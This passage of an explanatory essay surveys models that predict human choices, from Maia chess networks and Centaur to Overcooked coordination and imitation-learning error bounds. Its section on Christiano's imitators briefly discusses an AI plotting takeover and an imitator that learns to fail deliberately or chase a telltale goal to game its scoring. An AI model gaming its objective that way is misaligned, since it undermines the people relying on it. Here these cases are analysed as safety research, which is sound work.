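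Rarity alone shouldn't make a move's predicted probability too low, because log loss rewards accurate probabilities for rare moves too. A network may still predict rare blunders badly, because it has seen few examples and improving on them lowers its average loss very little. We can't tell from its top guesses whether it does.

A *calibration test* could show whether a model predicts blunders as often as people make them. For each position, researchers would add up the probabilities that the model gives to blunders, and then collect, say, 10,000 positions where the total is about 20 percent. If the model is well calibrated, players should have blundered in about 2,000 of them, and chance would typically shift that number by only about 40. If players had blundered in 3,000, the model would be underestimating how often people blunder.

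Researchers would have to repeat the test for different ratings and amounts of time left. Otherwise, a model that predicted too many blunders for strong players and too few for weak ones could pass because the errors cancelled out. Passing also wouldn't prove that the model is useful, because a model that predicted the average blunder rate in every position would be well calibrated overall without distinguishing difficult positions from easy ones.

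The specialised blunder networks would probably fail this test without a correction, because blunders made up half of their training examples. If people blunder on 10 percent of moves in ordinary games, a position where such a network gives a 50 percent chance of a blunder is average, and the real chance is 10 percent.

### Recognising a player

Players with the same rating also have different habits, which can be distinctive enough to identify them. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a network to turn each game into a list of 512 numbers, so that games by the same player get similar lists. To identify an unknown player, they averaged the lists from that player's games and found the known player with the most similar average.

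Given 100 games by an unknown player and 100 by each of 2,844 candidates, a model chose the right candidate 98 percent of the time. Many people play the same openings repeatedly, which makes this task easier. A simple method that compared only the first five moves of each game was right 93 percent of the time.

When the researchers removed the first 15 moves of every game, the network was still right 86 percent of the time, while the simple method, using the next five moves, fell to 24 percent. The network also worked well among players who were all rated close to 1900, so it wasn't just measuring strength.

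But some of the remaining success may be due to openings, which affect the kinds of positions that come later. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether they opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets looked as different, on average, as games by different people. Someone who switched openings would therefore be harder to recognise, even if they still made decisions the same way.

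The network did much worse on top players, whose games it hadn't trained on. It identified 31 percent of them from among 2,157 candidates. That is far better than chance, so these players have recognisable styles, but what the network learned from amateurs only partly carried over to them.

### Predicting one person's moves

To predict individual players rather than recognise them, McIlroy-Young and colleagues took the version of Maia for players in the 1900s and continued training it on one person's games. They had expected that these personal models would not do much better than a model of a whole group. With enough games, they did:

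| Games the person had played | Maia version nearest their rating | Personal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With only 1,000 games, training made the predictions worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning the network learned accidental details of those games that didn't apply to new ones. With more training games, the personal models kept their advantage throughout each game, even though only about 0.02 percent of positions after 15 moves by each player had appeared in the training games. The models therefore weren't just memorising openings.

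The researchers also used the personal models to identify players. They ran all 400 models on 100 games by one player and chose the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98.3 percent of the time, and 98.9 percent when they used only the player's blunders. That difference is only two or three players, so it doesn't show that blunders alone work better. But by the researchers' count only about 35 percent of moves were blunders, so they got about the same accuracy from much less data, which suggests that people's mistakes are especially personal.

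A model that is wrong about more than 40 percent of a person's moves can identify that person almost every time, because a small advantage in accuracy adds up over many moves. Suppose the right model predicts 55 percent of moves and a wrong one predicts 50 percent. Over 3,000 moves, they would get about 1,650 and 1,500 right, while chance typically changes each total by only about 27.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also proved a general guarantee. If there are *n* candidates and the right model's accuracy is higher by a fraction *ε*, then it will come first with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* whenever the number of moves is greater than

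(24/*ε*²) × (ln *n* + ln(1/*δ*))

For 400 candidates, an accuracy of 55 percent against 50 percent (so *ε* is 0.1) and a 90 percent chance of success, this gives just under 20,000 moves. In practice, 100 games were enough, and they contain only a few thousand moves, so the guarantee is very cautious. It also assumes that the models' successes on different moves are independent.

### From 5,000 games to 20

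Few people have played enough games for a personal model of this kind. *Learning to Imitate with Less* estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours, and that less than 1 percent of Lichess players have played that many. It presents Maia4All, which can adapt to a new player with far fewer games in three steps:

1. **It learns from players with many games.** The researchers retrain Maia-2 on a set of very active players, called prototypes, from every rating group. Each prototype gets its own list of numbers in place of the one Maia-2 uses for everyone at that rating.
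2. **It finds similar players.** A second network compares the new player's games with those of the prototypes, and the program blends the lists of the closest matches.
3. **It adjusts the blended list.** The program changes this list to fit the new player's games and leaves the rest of the model alone.

With 20 games, accuracy rose from Maia-2's 51.5 percent to 53.2 percent, and with 500 games it reached 53.7 percent. Adjusting Maia-2 directly to the same 20 games, without prototypes, gave only 51.9 percent.

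Most of the gain came from the first 20 games, and the next 480 added only about 0.4 points, possibly because much of what looks like personal style is common to a type of player, and a few games are enough to identify the type. But retraining on prototypes also changed the model for everyone, so part of the gain may be unrelated to the particular player. Researchers could check this by fitting the model to 20 games by someone else with the same rating. If that helped just as much, the gain wouldn't be personal.

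### The strongest players

Personal models have helped much less with the strongest players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 leading players of the twentieth century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent, and accuracy fell slightly for a few players.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found little benefit for grandmasters in early tests. They suggested that the strongest players choose nearly optimal moves, so a model of human habits has less to add. But Maia-2 may be a poor starting point, because it puts everyone rated above 2000 in one group. Maia-3 predicts strong players much better, even without being given their identities.

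Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that accuracy is also the wrong measure of style, because it penalises a model whenever a player could reasonably have chosen something else. They propose comparing the overall distribution of a player's moves with the model's. They plot each move as a point on a map, based on the board before and after it, then divide the map into 225 squares and count the points in each. They compare the two distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap.

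The measure can distinguish between players. Two sets of games by the same player differed by at most 0.069, while sets by different players differed by at least 0.101. When the researchers added search to the adapted model, its accuracy fell from 45.5 to 26.3 percent, but the divergence improved from 0.141 to 0.101. By this measure, the model seemed closer to the players' styles even though it chose their actual moves much less often.

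The researchers admit that search and the map may just have smoothed out real differences. A more basic problem is that the measure compares totals, so a model could make the right kinds of moves about as often as Kasparov did, but in the wrong positions. Log loss also allows for natural variation, but it scores the prediction in each position.

### What is still missing

The gains from these inputs overlap, so we can't add them up. A person's recent moves, for example, partly reveal who is playing. Otter uses the clock and the history but doesn't model the individual, while Maia4All models the individual but uses neither the clock nor the history. A model that used all three might do better than either, but we don't know by how much.

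Even the personal models trained on the most games missed 42 percent of moves. Some of this error must be irreducible, since the same player doesn't always make the same choice in the same position. The choice could depend on what they happened to notice, how tired they were or what they thought their opponent was planning, and game records contain none of this.

Researchers could estimate how much of the prediction error is irreducible by showing people positions from their own old games, with the same time on the clock, and asking them to choose again. If people repeated their original move 60 percent of the time, then by the limits in the previous section, the best possible accuracy for a predictor with the same information would be between 60 and 77 percent. The test would work only if the players had forgotten the games and tried as hard as they did when the result counted.

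## Evidence from other human choices

Finding a good chess move takes skill, but anyone with a calculator can work out which of two gambles pays more on average by multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results. A 50 percent chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, yet many people would take a certain $45 instead.

Gambles therefore test whether the chess pattern holds when the task itself is trivial. They are a less clean test in one way, because nearly every chess player wants to win, but someone who takes the $45 may just dislike risk, which isn't a mistake. The option with the higher expected value is best only for someone who wants as much money as possible in the long run.

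### Nearly ten thousand pairs of gambles

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. The researchers paid each participant according to one randomly selected choice, which gave people a reason to choose carefully.

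They then compared increasingly flexible theories. *Expected utility theory* allows an extra dollar to matter less to someone who is already winning a lot. *Prospect theory* also allows people to give probabilities the wrong weight, for instance by treating a 5 percent chance as 10 percent. The researchers used neural networks to find the best-fitting curves for both theories, and the Boltzmann model to turn the resulting values into probabilities of choosing each gamble. Finally, they trained an unconstrained network, which received every payoff and probability in both gambles and could use any pattern in them.

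| Model | Pairs in which it picked the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

We can't compare these figures with the 57 percent in chess, because there are only two options here and the model has to predict the majority's choice, which is easier than predicting one person's.

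The network's advantage appeared only with a lot of data. On datasets as small as the earlier ones, theories written by people predicted choices better than networks. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) attributes this to the noise in human choices, which standard machine learning needs huge samples to overcome. Its solution was to train networks first on artificial choices generated from psychological theories, then on a small number of real ones.

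Peterson and colleagues also found that some of the simpler theories' largest errors involved pairs in which every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. A program that looks for the best choice never takes the worse gamble in such a pair, but some people do. The mixture in the table gives that mistake a fixed probability estimated from the data. For other pairs, it blends two curves for money and two for probabilities, in proportions that depend on both gambles. It did almost as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data, so much of what the network had learned can be described fairly compactly.

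### How much of a choice anyone could predict

Chess researchers can't easily measure the highest accuracy a predictor could reach, because most positions occur only once. In an experiment, they can give many people the same question. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, used this to calculate how much of the predictable variation in people's choices a theory captures:

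completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

The naive error is the error of a simple rule, such as guessing at random. To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers predicted each answer from other people's answers to the same question. A theory with a completeness of 100 percent can still often be wrong, but nobody could improve on it without more information about the question or the person.

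In one experiment, 179 students named the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. A naive rule that predicted they would name the lottery's expected value had a mean squared error of 103.81. The error was 99.67 for expected utility theory and 67.38 for prospect theory, and the lowest achievable error was 65.58. Expected utility theory therefore achieved 11 percent of the possible reduction in error, and prospect theory achieved 95 percent.

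| What the theory had to predict | Naive error | Theory's error | Lowest achievable error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The value a student puts on a lottery | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a game with no obviously bad action | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move in a game with a tempting cooperative outcome | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 67% |
| First move in a game where one action is much better against a random opponent | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
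| The last of eight coin tosses a person makes up | 0.25 | not given here | not given here | 24% |

The correct answer to the arithmetic is a poor prediction for lotteries too, but a formula with four adjustable numbers captures nearly everything that can be predicted from the lottery alone. Nobody has found a formula that short for the moves of a 1500-rated chess player. With the values that Fudenberg and colleagues fitted, the lottery formula treats a 5 percent chance of winning as about 10 percent, a 50 percent chance as about 33 percent and a 95 percent chance as about 70 percent.

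Even the best rule has 63 percent of the naive rule's squared error. Students valued the same lottery differently, and a rule based only on the lottery can't account for those differences. Here too, better predictions would require information about the person.

The 95 percent figure also calls for caution. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that prospect theory may score well because it can fit almost any pattern of choices, whether or not people choose that way. Each lottery also had only two possible outcomes, and prospect theory had clear room for improvement on Peterson and colleagues' much broader set of gambles.

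The games in the table have two players, who each choose one of three actions at the same time. Working out what perfectly rational players would do has turned out to be a poor way to predict a newcomer's first move. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory in which some players choose at random, some choose the best reply to random play, and others choose the best reply to a mixture of those two types. In all these games, the theory's most likely action was the one with the highest average payoff against an opponent who chooses at random.

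That guess was nearly as good as possible when one action was much better by this standard, just as chess players are easier to predict when one move stands out. In the other games, it missed about a third of the predictable variation. Error alone is misleading, as the second and third rows of the table show. The theory made fewer errors in the games with a tempting cooperative outcome only because people's moves there were more predictable.

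The gap between doing a task and predicting people's choices in it is widest when people make up coin tosses. A computer can easily produce a random sequence. People who try to make one up expect a long run of heads to end sooner than it would by chance, but the better of two theories built on this idea captured only 24 percent of what was predictable. With 21,975 sequences and only 128 possible combinations for the first seven tosses, the researchers could predict the eighth much better from a simple table of past answers than from the theory.

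### One model for 160 experiments

Each of these theories covers one kind of choice. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a single model, Centaur, for many kinds. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and every key they pressed. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

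Centaur is Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, plus a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15 percent of that number. The researchers left the original parameters alone and adjusted only the new ones, to make the participants' actual choices more probable. They trained on 90 percent of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tried experiments that weren't in the training data. These are the average log losses, in nats:

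| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A log loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was available.

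The specialised models were at some disadvantage because each had to use one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such a model to each participant separately. Centaur could adjust its predictions based on a participant's earlier choices.

### What the critics of Centaur found

Centaur might predict well without using the task at all, for example because people tend to repeat the key they just pressed. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when given only the sequence of keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand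 instructions.

The false order is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still contained the participant's earlier choices, which plainly didn't follow the order. Anyone predicting that participant's choices should ignore the order too. Centaur also did best on every task with the full, correct text, so it was using at least some of the information that Liu and Ding removed.

In a broader test, Oh and Gobet (2026, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*) trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84 percent of their advantage over random guessing. When the researchers also hid the details of what participants saw and were told, for instance by replacing the actual number of points with "some points", the predictions became worse than random guessing.

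So key-press habits alone can't explain the accuracy of these models. But the drop may exaggerate how much they depend on the details, because predictions worse than chance suggest that the unfamiliar wording led to wrong predictions as well as removing information. Oh and Gobet tested smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

A model can predict a person's choices well and still behave unlike that person when it acts alone, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants an imitator. Suppose someone chooses between two buttons 100 times and switches just once, when the first button stops paying. A rule that always predicts the same button as last time is right about 98 of the 99 later choices. But if the rule makes the choices itself, it never switches.

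Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur and Llama on a task with two options. The first option gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, and after 50 choices these rates swapped. Centaur predicted a learner's choices better than Llama did, but when the models made their own choices, Centaur adapted to the swap less well. In some runs it stayed with the first option to the end. The learner was a simple simulation, but real people do switch within several choices.

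Another task used data from 31 people. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because what they learn can still help with later choices. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played alone it didn't explore more with six choices left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as much as people in the same task, 54.1 points against 52.8, and explored to a similar degree. Both findings could be right, because a model can match people's average score without changing its behaviour when they would.

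*Centaur: A model without a theory* objects that Binz and colleagues didn't test their model, Centaur, severely enough, that it lacks the basic limits of a human mind, and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Pirolli (2025) also makes the complaint about explanation in *Not Even Wrong*. A predictor doesn't have to explain anything, though the complaint matters a great deal to psychologists. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. A missing memory limit will cause prediction errors wherever people forget and the model doesn't.

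When Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's study for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, they didn't answer. But in a later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), the same group tested Centaur on new tasks and found that it predicted people consistently better than a version without the extra training. This is some evidence against the charge that Centaur memorised patterns in its training data, because quirks of the old experiments would hardly help with new ones.

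That result doesn't answer Namazova and colleagues, since it also concerns only the next choice. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) is more relevant here. It used an AI system to develop theories from the choices of participants simulated by Centaur, then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. Its main finding is that such theories can carry over to people, so Centaur's behaviour when it acts alone is at least good enough to learn something from.

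### Does a more capable model predict people better?

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, which let us compare the effects of general capability and data about people. Across the eight they compared most closely, training on human choices lowered the log loss in familiar experiments by an average of 0.19 nats. Increasing the size of one model from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters lowered it by only 0.02 nats. With the right training settings, the 0.6-billion model matched their copy of Centaur, which is more than 100 times larger.

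As in chess, the models needed data about people, and extra ability hardly helped once they had it. But when Oh and Gobet turned to 18 unfamiliar experiments, larger models did clearly better, and the best and worst of the eight models differed by 0.24 nats, compared with 0.03 in the familiar experiments. Only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices. A more capable model seems to be a better guide when researchers have no data about how people behave in a task.

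The research on reading described earlier suggests the opposite. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022) found that larger models matched reading times less well. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, Oh (2023) traced most of the problem to the amount of training text. The match improved up to about two billion tokens and then got worse.

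For human choices more broadly, Binz and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the difficulty to post-training, the further training that developers give models to follow instructions, reason or handle images. They assembled Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and compared *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison.

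The average effect was small (0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason), but it has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the effect for instruction-following models was 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Meanwhile, the base models got better at predicting people with each generation.

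So whether a better model is worse at predicting people depends on how it was improved. Models have continued to get better at it by learning to predict more text, but learning to give correct answers has made them worse. The decline was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where people's mistakes are a large part of what a model has to predict. Binz and colleagues found that post-training also made models' top guesses less accurate, so the decline isn't only due to overconfidence, which wouldn't have changed that accuracy.

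Earlier studies that Binz and colleagues cite fit this explanation. Early language models showed many human biases, and newer ones with more post-training tend to answer more rationally. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports a related problem, in which models overestimated how rational people were when predicting their decisions.

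This is a problem for a tutoring program that needs to practise on a simulated weak student. To play the child with the subtraction bug, a model has to write 45 for 52 − 17, although its developers trained it to write 35. Binz and colleagues think that simulated learners, among other uses, will need a different kind of post-training. This might work, because extra training made Centaur better at predicting people.

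### Digital twins

Some researchers want a model that answers as a particular person would, often called a *digital twin*. The usual method is to describe the person to the model first. Binz and colleagues tested this by putting a short interview before each experiment, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The interview made almost no difference, with effects ranging from 0.02 standard deviations worse to 0.02 better. This was true even in studies of child development, where age is known to matter.

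Descriptions of this kind may still help with surveys. Suppose 60 percent of a town supports a new road. A model that gives every resident a 60 percent chance of supporting it gets the total right but does not distinguish supporters from opponents. Binz and colleagues accept earlier findings that described personas can match a population's answers, but their own result is about individuals.

A person's past choices seem to help a model predict what they will do in a different task. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) gave a model a participant's choices in one psychological task and asked it to predict the same participant's choices in another. The model did better with those choices than with only a description of the new task. Its predictions got worse when it was given somebody else's choices instead, so the benefit came from knowing the individual. This agrees with the chess results, where 20 of a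 player's own games were enough to improve a model's predictions.

### When the task includes a person

A program can do well at chess and gambling without predicting anybody, but some tasks require predicting another person. Suppose two cooks approach each other in a narrow kitchen. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass, and otherwise they get stuck. Neither side is better in itself, so to choose well, each cook has to predict which side the other will take.

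Two copies of a program that practise together might settle on always keeping left and never get stuck. If the program then meets a person who keeps right 70 percent of the time, it succeeds in only 30 percent of encounters. More practice with its copy won't help, because it already succeeds every time with the copy.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) studied this in a game based on Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. Agents that had trained only with themselves did very well when paired with themselves. When paired with a model that imitated human players, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with that model. The difference also appeared with real people, but it was smaller. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to their partner during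 the game.

An agent could also learn without human games, by practising with many artificial partners that do things in different ways and then working out which of them a new partner resembles. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) did this with an agent called CoMeDi. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only agent tested to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The evidence is fairly weak, because it comes from one kitchen and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

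CoMeDi's method resembles how a teacher diagnoses a subtraction bug. The difficult part is having a good catalogue of possibilities, after which a few observations may be enough to choose among them. In 2,349 of the 5,000 situations with human partners, one of its known conventions fitted with a probability above 50 percent.

### How accurate the model of a person must be

As in rock-paper-scissors, a rough model can be enough. The cook in the narrow kitchen needs to know only which side the other person is more likely to choose. A model is most likely to get this wrong when the person chooses each side about equally often, and then the mistake makes little difference. If the person keeps right 52 percent of the time and the cook wrongly keeps left, the cook gets past in 48 percent of encounters instead of 52 percent.

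There is a general limit of this kind for a single decision:

loss from trusting the model ≤ 2 × error in the predicted probabilities × range of payoffs

Here the error is the largest amount by which the model misjudges the probability of any group of actions, and the range is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. A wrong model can misjudge the value of each option by at most the error times the range. In the worst case, it overrates the option it recommends by that much and underrates the best one by the same amount, so the recommended option is worse than the best by twice the error times the range.

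When payoffs vary widely, a small prediction error can cause large losses. Suppose a cook saves time worth 1 point by stepping in front of a partner, but loses 99 points if the partner moves forward and they collide. Stepping in front is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1 percent. If the model predicts 0.5 percent and the true chance is 3 percent, the cook steps forward and loses 2 points on average each time. Yet the model is excellent by the usual scores: its top prediction is right 97 percent of the time, and the KL divergence from the person's true behaviour is only 0.03 nats.

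A whole game involves many such decisions, and the partner may change what they do in response. That may be why a planning program in Carroll and colleagues' experiments benefited from a model of its partner only when the model was exact. Agents that watch their partner and adjust can use a less accurate one.

To predict a person's choices, a model needs to cover the preferences that person might have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cooking game in which an agent's human partner picks up only tomatoes, though onions are also available, perhaps because they dislike onions. The agent had trained with a variety of artificial partners, but they all played to maximise the game's score, and none had a preference like this. It added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper concludes that the training partners should include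 some with preferences that the game doesn't reward.

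## What an imperfect imitator does, and whether it is safe

In his Arbital essay, Christiano addresses several obvious problems with his copycat, which does whatever it predicts its user would do. A person is never in the machine's position, but they could operate the machine by remote control, which puts their actions in the same format as the machine's. The person may also know things the machine can't observe, but that only makes them harder to predict, and the predictor makes the best prediction it can from its sensor readings. If predicting someone's plan requires planning, the predictor can use a planning algorithm.

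In return, the user gets the promise that the imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do". For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would do that in its place. This is true of a perfect copy, but Christiano objects that most realistic systems can't copy a person exactly in any complicated activity, and that it isn't clear what a nearly perfect copy should do.

### The robot that learns to fail

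In Christiano's example, a person trying to stack some blocks succeeds 95 percent of the time, in about 3 seconds. Otherwise, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

We would like the robot to stack the blocks slowly. But here is how four robots score as imitators, treating quick stacking, slow stacking and failing as three different actions:

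| What the robot does | How often it matches the person | KL(robot‖human) | KL(human‖robot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Fails half the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 2.5% | infinite | infinite |
| Fails 5% of the time, otherwise stacks slowly | 0.25% | infinite | infinite |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite |

KL(robot‖human) weights each outcome by how often the robot produces it. A robot that always fails does something the person does 5 percent of the time, so its divergence is ln(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats. A robot that ever stacks slowly does something the person never does, so its divergence is infinite. Even if the person stacked slowly once in a million attempts, a robot that always stacked slowly would have a divergence of 13.8 nats, still far worse than always failing.

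KL(human‖robot) weights each behaviour by how likely the person is to do it. The person usually stacks quickly, which this robot can't do, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does. Ordinary imitation learning minimises this divergence, which here doesn't distinguish a useful robot from a useless one.

Michael Cohen, Hutter's co-author, didn't see why a good sequence predictor would have this problem. Such a predictor updates its probabilities after each of the person's actions, which amounts to minimising KL(human‖robot). He accepted that it could fail like the robot if it had too little data or approximated badly, but otherwise he expected it to learn as much of the person's behaviour as it could. He thought that wanting the robot to just solve the task amounted to wanting a safe general AI, which would be better than an imitator.

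A small change to the example supports him. Suppose one in a thousand of the robot's attempts to stack is quick by chance. KL(human‖robot) is then finite and lowest, at 6.6 nats, when the robot tries to stack 95 percent of the time and fails on purpose 5 percent of the time. That is much closer to what we want. KL(robot‖human) is still lowest when the robot always fails.

But his reply doesn't help the original robot, whose arm would be too slow to copy the quick stack even if it predicted it perfectly. The robot then needs a substitute action, and a prediction of what the person would do doesn't include what they would accept instead. Christiano's fallback is to maximise something, such as an inferred goal or a person's rating of each action. He concludes that a real imitator may do things its user wouldn't, and that we shouldn't want a guarantee against this, because it would rule out stacking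 slowly.

### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person should change as well. The scheme has three players: Hugh, who is a person, Arthur, an AI system learning the task, and Eva, an AI system that tries to tell them apart. They play repeated rounds:

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the results and guesses which is whose.
3. Arthur changes his behaviour to look more like Hugh.
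4. Hugh changes his to look more like Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

In the block example, Eva soon notices that Hugh is faster than Arthur, so Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can then look like Hugh by stacking slowly. Because Eva can tell a standing tower from a collapsed one, the rule now favours success instead of failure.

Arthur tries only to win a guessing game, not to bring about any result in the world, and Hugh makes all the choices about how to achieve the task. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, Arthur also has a reason to avoid it, because Hugh wouldn't take it and taking it would give Arthur away.

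The scheme can teach Arthur only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way, which Christiano calls their intersection. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur can't learn to cross a room, although each could do it alone. The intersection may be much weaker than either Hugh or Arthur, so the scheme limits an AI system to less than it could achieve by itself. Christiano planned to overcome this limit with further methods that build on the result, but he was less sure that those would work.

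*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* applies the idea to a video game in which a person sometimes collects a star and the program can't learn how. An evaluator may start classifying any player who collects a star as human. The program then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have scored as well as the person in other ways. The person can prevent this by not collecting stars.

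That remedy requires the person to find out what distinguishes them from the imitator, which is easy with a star but may be very hard with a subtle difference in style. It also rules out most existing data, such as the Lichess games used to train Maia, because the players weren't trying to be easy to copy. Christiano still thought the main problem with mimicry was that learning to imitate someone is often harder than achieving the goal by other means.

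### How small errors grow

The blocks example has only one step. In a longer task, an imitator's errors also change the situations it faces later. A program that learns to drive by imitating a careful driver sees very few examples of a car with two wheels on the grass, so if it drifts off the road, it has to act in a situation it has learned little about.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that in the situations a demonstrator meets, the imitator errs with probability ε at each step, and the task has T steps. The chance of at least one error is then at most Tε. In the worst case, the first error takes the imitator somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong, up to T of them. Therefore

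expected extra errors ≤ T × Tε = T²ε

Some tasks come close to this. Imagine a program that has to write a row of identical digits, all 0s or all 1s, by copying the previous digit. It slips once in a thousand digits. If someone corrects each slip immediately, the program makes 0.1 errors on average in a row of 100. If it copies its own output, a slip affects every digit that follows until another slip happens to reverse it. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula that fits this case:

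expected errors = T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε)

For 100 digits it gives 4.7 errors, 47 times as many as with corrections. For 200 digits it gives 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

Errors build up much less if the imitator learns how to recover. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger for teaching it:

1. Train the imitator on the demonstrator's actions.
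2. Let it act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the imitator and repeat.

When the demonstrator can correct an error within a few steps, the loss grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². The method did better than earlier ones at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. But the demonstrator has to keep answering questions, sometimes about situations they would never have gotten into.

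### When errors don't build up, and when they get worse

The quadratic bound describes the worst case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that training with log loss on recorded demonstrations can avoid it. Their clearest result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, that the imitator can represent that behaviour exactly, and that one set of parameters handles every step. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't depend on the length of the task, as long as the total reward available stays the same.

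Log loss can do this because it adds up over a whole demonstration, so it limits the chance that the imitator ever departs from the demonstrator. Until the imitator departs, both are in the same situations, so it hasn't reached an unfamiliar one. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse.

People don't meet the first condition, because their choices vary. Foster and colleagues show that when a demonstrator's choices vary and there is something to win or lose at every step, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with the square of the task's length.

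Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied imitators that can't represent the demonstrator exactly, such as a small language model learning from all the text on the internet. Even if a good approximation is available, training with log loss may miss it and choose one whose error grows in proportion to the length of the text. If the model gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, as with the robot with the slow arm, the result can be arbitrarily bad. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no training score that adds up separate steps can keep the error from growing with length. Another method can, but it is impractical to compute.

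Continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, are harder still to imitate. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the physical system naturally damps disturbances. The result covers imitators whose actions change smoothly with the situation and involve at most a simple kind of randomness. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and any such imitator that copies the demonstrations well makes one of the systems unstable.

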